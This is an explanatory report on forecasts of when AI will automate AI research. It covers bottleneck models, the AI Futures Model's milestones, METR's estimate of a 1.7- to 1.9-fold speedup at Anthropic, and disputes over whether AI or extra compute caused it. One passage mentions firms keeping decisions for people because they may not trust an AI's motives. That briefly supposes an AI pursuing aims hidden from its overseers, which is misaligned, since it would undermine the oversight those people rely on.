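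The tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research, and halving their share of the original work doubles the maximum speedup. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, these tasks eventually determine the pace of progress if their share shrinks too slowly, however good AI becomes at everything else. Wider skills are also not enough by themselves in this model, because agents must take less computing power to run as well. Otherwise, a company that has a fixed number of chips and teaches its agents new tasks only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

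Cunningham and colleagues estimated whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For this to happen, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would rise 2.4-fold, short of the fourfold rise needed. They think the effect has been growing, and their data are poor, so it could pass the threshold soon. A several-fold speedup can happen even below the threshold, since companies keep adding chips and staff.

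The feedback could also stall if AI improves at the wrong skills. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's coauthors mention gains that are specific to algorithms or to research and development. For example, models might become superb at making training code efficient but hardly improve at choosing research problems. That would stand in the way of claim 2. If models improved at every part of AI research but not at other work, only claim 3 would fail. The two researchers don't find the evidence for either possibility overwhelming.

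Judgement about large experiments is probably the gap most likely to last. Greenblatt picked it as the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets few attempts at a near-flagship training run. A company that made 20 decisions a year about which ideas deserve such a run would need 300 years to collect 6,000 examples, the number of pairs Wen, Si and colleagues used to train their model to predict research results. The company would instead have to rely on skills learned from small experiments carrying over to large ones.

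Greenblatt's views on this are mixed. In spring 2026 he wrote that taste was improving much more slowly than agents' other abilities and didn't seem to carry over well from one field to another. In the later debate he expected training on many small research tasks to carry over to real research fairly well, "but not amazing". He also noted that companies can make large runs less decisive by training smaller flagship models more often, which gives them more chances to learn but sacrifices some performance.

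Other gaps could persist for less technical reasons. If a research group makes its important decisions in conversation and records only the outcome, a model has little to learn from. The skills research needs may also change as the field uses up its easy improvements, so a model trained on past successes is always somewhat out of date. A company may also keep some decisions for people even when AI could make them well, because it doesn't trust the AI's motives or because a person has to be accountable for the result.

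## Forecasts built on partial automation

Forecasters have tried to work out when the remaining gaps will close. Their models mostly follow four steps:

1. Extrapolate a measure of AI's coding ability, such as METR's time horizon, to the level at which AI could do all of a company's coding.
2. Convert the ability at each date into research labour, for example by estimating that engineers with AI work three times as fast.
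3. Combine that labour with research judgement and experiment compute to get the pace of progress.
4. Feed the faster progress back into the first step, so that later abilities arrive sooner.

The fourth step can bring the dates forward a lot. Suppose full automation is three years away at the old pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the multiple stays there, the wait falls to 21 months. If the multiple is 1.7 for the first year's worth of progress, 3 for the second and 6 for the third, the wait falls to 13 months.

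### The AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a much-discussed model of this kind, predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
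| Superhuman AI researcher | AI has the research taste of the best human researcher and makes human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder could still be much better at some skills than others. A superhuman AI researcher would need general intelligence within AI R&D, and the last milestone requires general intelligence in nearly every field.

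The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company that doubles both its training compute and the efficiency of its methods quadruples its effective compute. To predict when the automated coder will arrive, the model extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute grows, until the horizon is long enough that the forecaster thinks AI could replace the coding staff.

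The forecasts treat coding and research taste separately. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, and better taste gets more out of each experiment. In simplified form, the pace of software progress is the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each. The supply of compute limits only the number of experiments. With equal weights on labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, for example, 100 times the coding labour only doubles that number. If taste then triples the value of each experiment, progress is six times as fast, and most of the gain comes from taste.

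Once AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating only if AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of effective compute takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If better taste has made research 1.7 times as productive, the next doubling takes 12% less time. If research is only 1.3 times as productive, the next doubling takes 15% longer, and progress stops accelerating unless the company adds chips. The model's simulations include both outcomes. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to far surpassing people at everything within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years.

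The second half of the model has much less evidence behind it than the first. The model's creators say that only some of the parameters come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The model also has to extend its scale for taste beyond any human researcher. If the best researcher gets four times as much from an experiment as the median one, and the same multiplication continues upwards, a superintelligent AI researcher gets 16 times as much as the best person. Nobody knows whether that much more can be learned from an experiment.

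### Which assumptions move the dates most

The most influential parameter in the first stage sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes the first doubling takes four months. The table gives the number of months the time horizon takes to grow about a thousandfold or a millionfold.

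| Each further doubling takes | A thousandfold (10 doublings) | A millionfold (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 26 | 35 |
| The same time | 40 | 80 |
| 10% more time than the last | 64 | 229 |

We can't tell from the data which row is right, since a 10% change from one doubling to the next is hard to detect in a handful of doublings. No one knows how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, either. The AI Futures Project favours the first row because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

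Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called these weaknesses of the time horizon "huge" and added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, and extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI has no effect. If coding uplift is now 3, the excess is 2. If the excess doubles every six months and an automated coder needs an uplift of 33, it arrives after four doublings, in two years. It arrives six months later than that if the real uplift today is only 2, and two years later if the doubling time is a year. The forecast therefore depends more on the growth rate, which has to be estimated largely from people's reports of how much AI helps them. METR's first trial showed that such reports can be badly wrong.

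The project's dates have moved a long way in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Milestone and expected date |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028 |
| December 2025 | The same milestone in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

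The rows cover different milestones and different forecasters, so only the large changes between them mean much. The delay in December came mainly from a better account of how automation speeds up research, and less from new evidence. Lifland's range was very wide, with a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2085. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the time horizon's doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months and moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier.

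### The estimate behind the November update

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought the dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their largest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

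Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and looked at data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. The published calculation compares how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, it now rises by 19.

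That ratio of 1.9 depends on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable ones give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The acceleration is the extra 0.9 above a normal rate of 1, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use this figure. The next table shows how it changes with the two estimates it depends on.

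| Measured pace, relative to the past | If AI caused half of the increase | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of 1.7 or more by November. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The second row of the table gives almost the same range, so a forecaster who trusts the comparison with all developers has little reason to be surprised.

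A 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress would require researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works through the case where AI doubles overall progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows partly because companies use more training compute, and AI assistance doesn't speed up that part. So software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Let *k* be the share of past growth that came from training compute. Software then has to improve

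(2 − *k*) ÷ (1 − *k*)

times as fast as before, which is 2.5 times if *k* is one third and 3 times if it is one half. This matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

Improving software takes experiments as well as labour. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's final guess is that labour must become about 10 times as productive, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

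METR's estimate is far above what direct measurements have found. Trials on machine-learning work found speedups of about twofold, and technical workers put the value of their work at up to twice what it would be without AI. Those people had older models than Anthropic's researchers have now, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with a strong compute bottleneck. Even a 1.7-fold speedup of all progress requires software to improve 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could never more than double the pace of software progress. Either labour replaces compute more easily than that, or extra experiment compute contributed to the speedup, or the estimate is too high.

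### How the update gets from 1.7 to a date

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line and see when taste matches the best researcher | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of work at each level of Anthropic's automation index | Late 2027 |
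| Extrapolate how much more uplift each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods rely on Anthropic evidence from the same year, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Extrapolating the automation index is particularly risky, because many tasks may have passed its threshold at about the same time, and the remaining tasks are probably harder.

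The last row also needs care because the model gave a 1.7-fold speedup a very low probability, so only simulations with extreme parameters remain. In most of them, AI's research taste was already high in September 2026, about equal to the median researcher's. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

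Keeping only those simulations also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose METR would report a speedup this large 50% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After the report, someone who had given the speedup a 4% chance should raise that to about 17%, and someone who had given it 20% should raise that to about 56%. To be confident in the figure, a person must have already found it fairly plausible or trust METR's redacted evidence a good deal. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

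The update was published quickly and includes a warning that the modelling might contain errors. It reaches no strong conclusion about why the model had been wrong. A forecast that the pace will keep rising is more reliable than any specific month given in the table.

### Models with later dates, and a company's target

GATE, a model by Epoch AI, estimates the training compute needed for human-level AI by comparison with the human brain, while the AI Futures Model extrapolates benchmarks. GATE divides software and hardware research into many tasks and assumes that AI gradually takes them over as effective compute grows. The share of automated tasks and the amount of computing power determine how fast software improves, and better software further raises effective compute.

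The important number in such a model is the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and the amount needed to automate all of them. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, full automation comes four years after the 20% mark, or somewhat sooner because partial automation speeds up AI research. If the gap is a millionfold, full automation comes up to six years after the 20% mark.

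With its median parameters, GATE predicts human-level AI in 2034, according to the AI Futures Project's December 2025 comparison. Davidson's similar model first gave 2040, but it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data on compute and algorithms, which both improved faster than he expected. GATE's date may likewise depend as much on when its parameters were set as on its structure.

METR's simpler model, from February 2026, projects 99% automation of AI R&D around 2032. It doesn't separate research taste from engineering, so it avoids several guesses but can't show what happens if AI becomes a superb coder while its taste stays mediocre. Its author uses it only to forecast when automation arrives, not how fast AI improves afterwards. The model predates METR's assessment of Anthropic.

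The economist Charles Jones, whose weak-link argument came up earlier, expects bottlenecks to keep change gradual, though he forecasts economic growth rather than research milestones. His view is compatible with a doubling of research speed today, because speeding up many tasks can double output while a few slow ones remain, but it conflicts with extrapolating that doubling into a far larger speedup within a year or two. By contrast, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so sceptics can't examine it.

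In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it has met the first. OpenAI gave no probability of meeting the second, and it will decide what counts as meeting it. The 2028 goal helps predict where the company will put its money and staff, but it is weak evidence that the technology will be ready by then.

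### Whether progress has already sped up

All of these forecasts would gain support if AI in general were improving faster than before. The time horizon has certainly been growing faster.

| Source and period | Time for the horizon to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, historical average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
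| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | 4 to 4.5 months | 6- to 8-fold |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 3.5 months | 11-fold |

The first three rows come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last comes from an online post, *METR Time Horizons*. Based on these figures, the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four or less.

But the time horizon doesn't measure research output. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new hire or outside contractor than by an experienced employee. Most of the test tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Horizon length is also only loosely related to research speed. *METR Time Horizons* includes a guess that companies would roughly double their research speed in early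 2028, once models had horizons of about six months. If METR's assessment is right, Anthropic reached that speed more than a year early, with models that had shorter horizons.

METR's newest results, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggest that the abilities useful for AI research are still improving fast but becoming harder to measure. When a model completes nearly every task in a test, the result depends on the few longest ones, and a small change in those can shift the trend.

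Epoch's capability index, which covers more subjects, began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to explain the change, so the clearest acceleration in the public record came from a new way of training models rather than from AI doing research.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread that now covers METR's report, uses this history to question the estimate for Anthropic. In 2024 the trend sped up for OpenAI's models but not for Anthropic's. The slope of Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025 and has been about constant since. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This would also help explain why METR's estimate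 falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, because the earlier trend for the whole industry already reflected OpenAI's acceleration.

METR's account overlaps with this one, since METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% figure is about why progress is still fast now. Cotra thinks AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted, but Cotra's reasons for thinking so are redacted. The shape of the trend could help identify the cause. A one-off improvement in training should produce a bend followed by a straight line, while help from ever better AI should produce a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI has tested for acceleration by fitting both kinds of trend, including straight lines with at most one break, quadratics and exponentials. But a break and a gentle curve look much alike for the first year.

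Mowshowitz argues that the results from internal models favor a lasting acceleration over a single jump. The public models alone are consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the more recent internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump less plausible. This evidence is reasonable, though it consists of a few extra data points from one company. OpenAI's November report also includes an index of its own models' capabilities, but an index can show only that the models improved, not why.

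### Telling AI's help apart from compute and spending

AI assistance has improved while companies bought more chips, hired more people and spent more on data. No statistical method can reliably separate the effects of these causes, because they rose together and there is only one history to study.

The most obvious rival explanation for the recent jump is an unusually large increase in training compute, but METR is confident that this did not cause the jump at Anthropic. Experiment compute is a separate input, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for it brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. However, a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them.

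Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and experiment compute both double relative to their old trends, the pace of software progress doubles too. Doubling labour alone would make progress 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, which is 46% of that increase. If compute stayed on trend, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace.

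The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, not on data about what it did, so the 50% is no firmer than METR's 80%. The 50% also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. The distinction between direct and indirect contributions still matters for forecasting, because a company can give every researcher a better model overnight, but more chips require money, factories and electricity. An acceleration that needs both will therefore be slower than one that needs only better AI.

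Revenue figures pose a similar problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Combined growth can accelerate even when no company's growth does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so Anthropic's share kept rising. Suppose one company has revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has revenue of 10 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Anyone who uses revenue to forecast when the automated coder will arrive has to decide whether to extrapolate the total or each company's revenue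 separately.

The question of credit matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

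Data from the next year should distinguish between the explanations better than more analysis of the past year. If late adoption of reasoning training caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company's pace of progress should stay near its present level or fall back. If AI caused most of the acceleration, the pace should rise clearly above twice the old rate during 2027, even in months when the company adds few chips.
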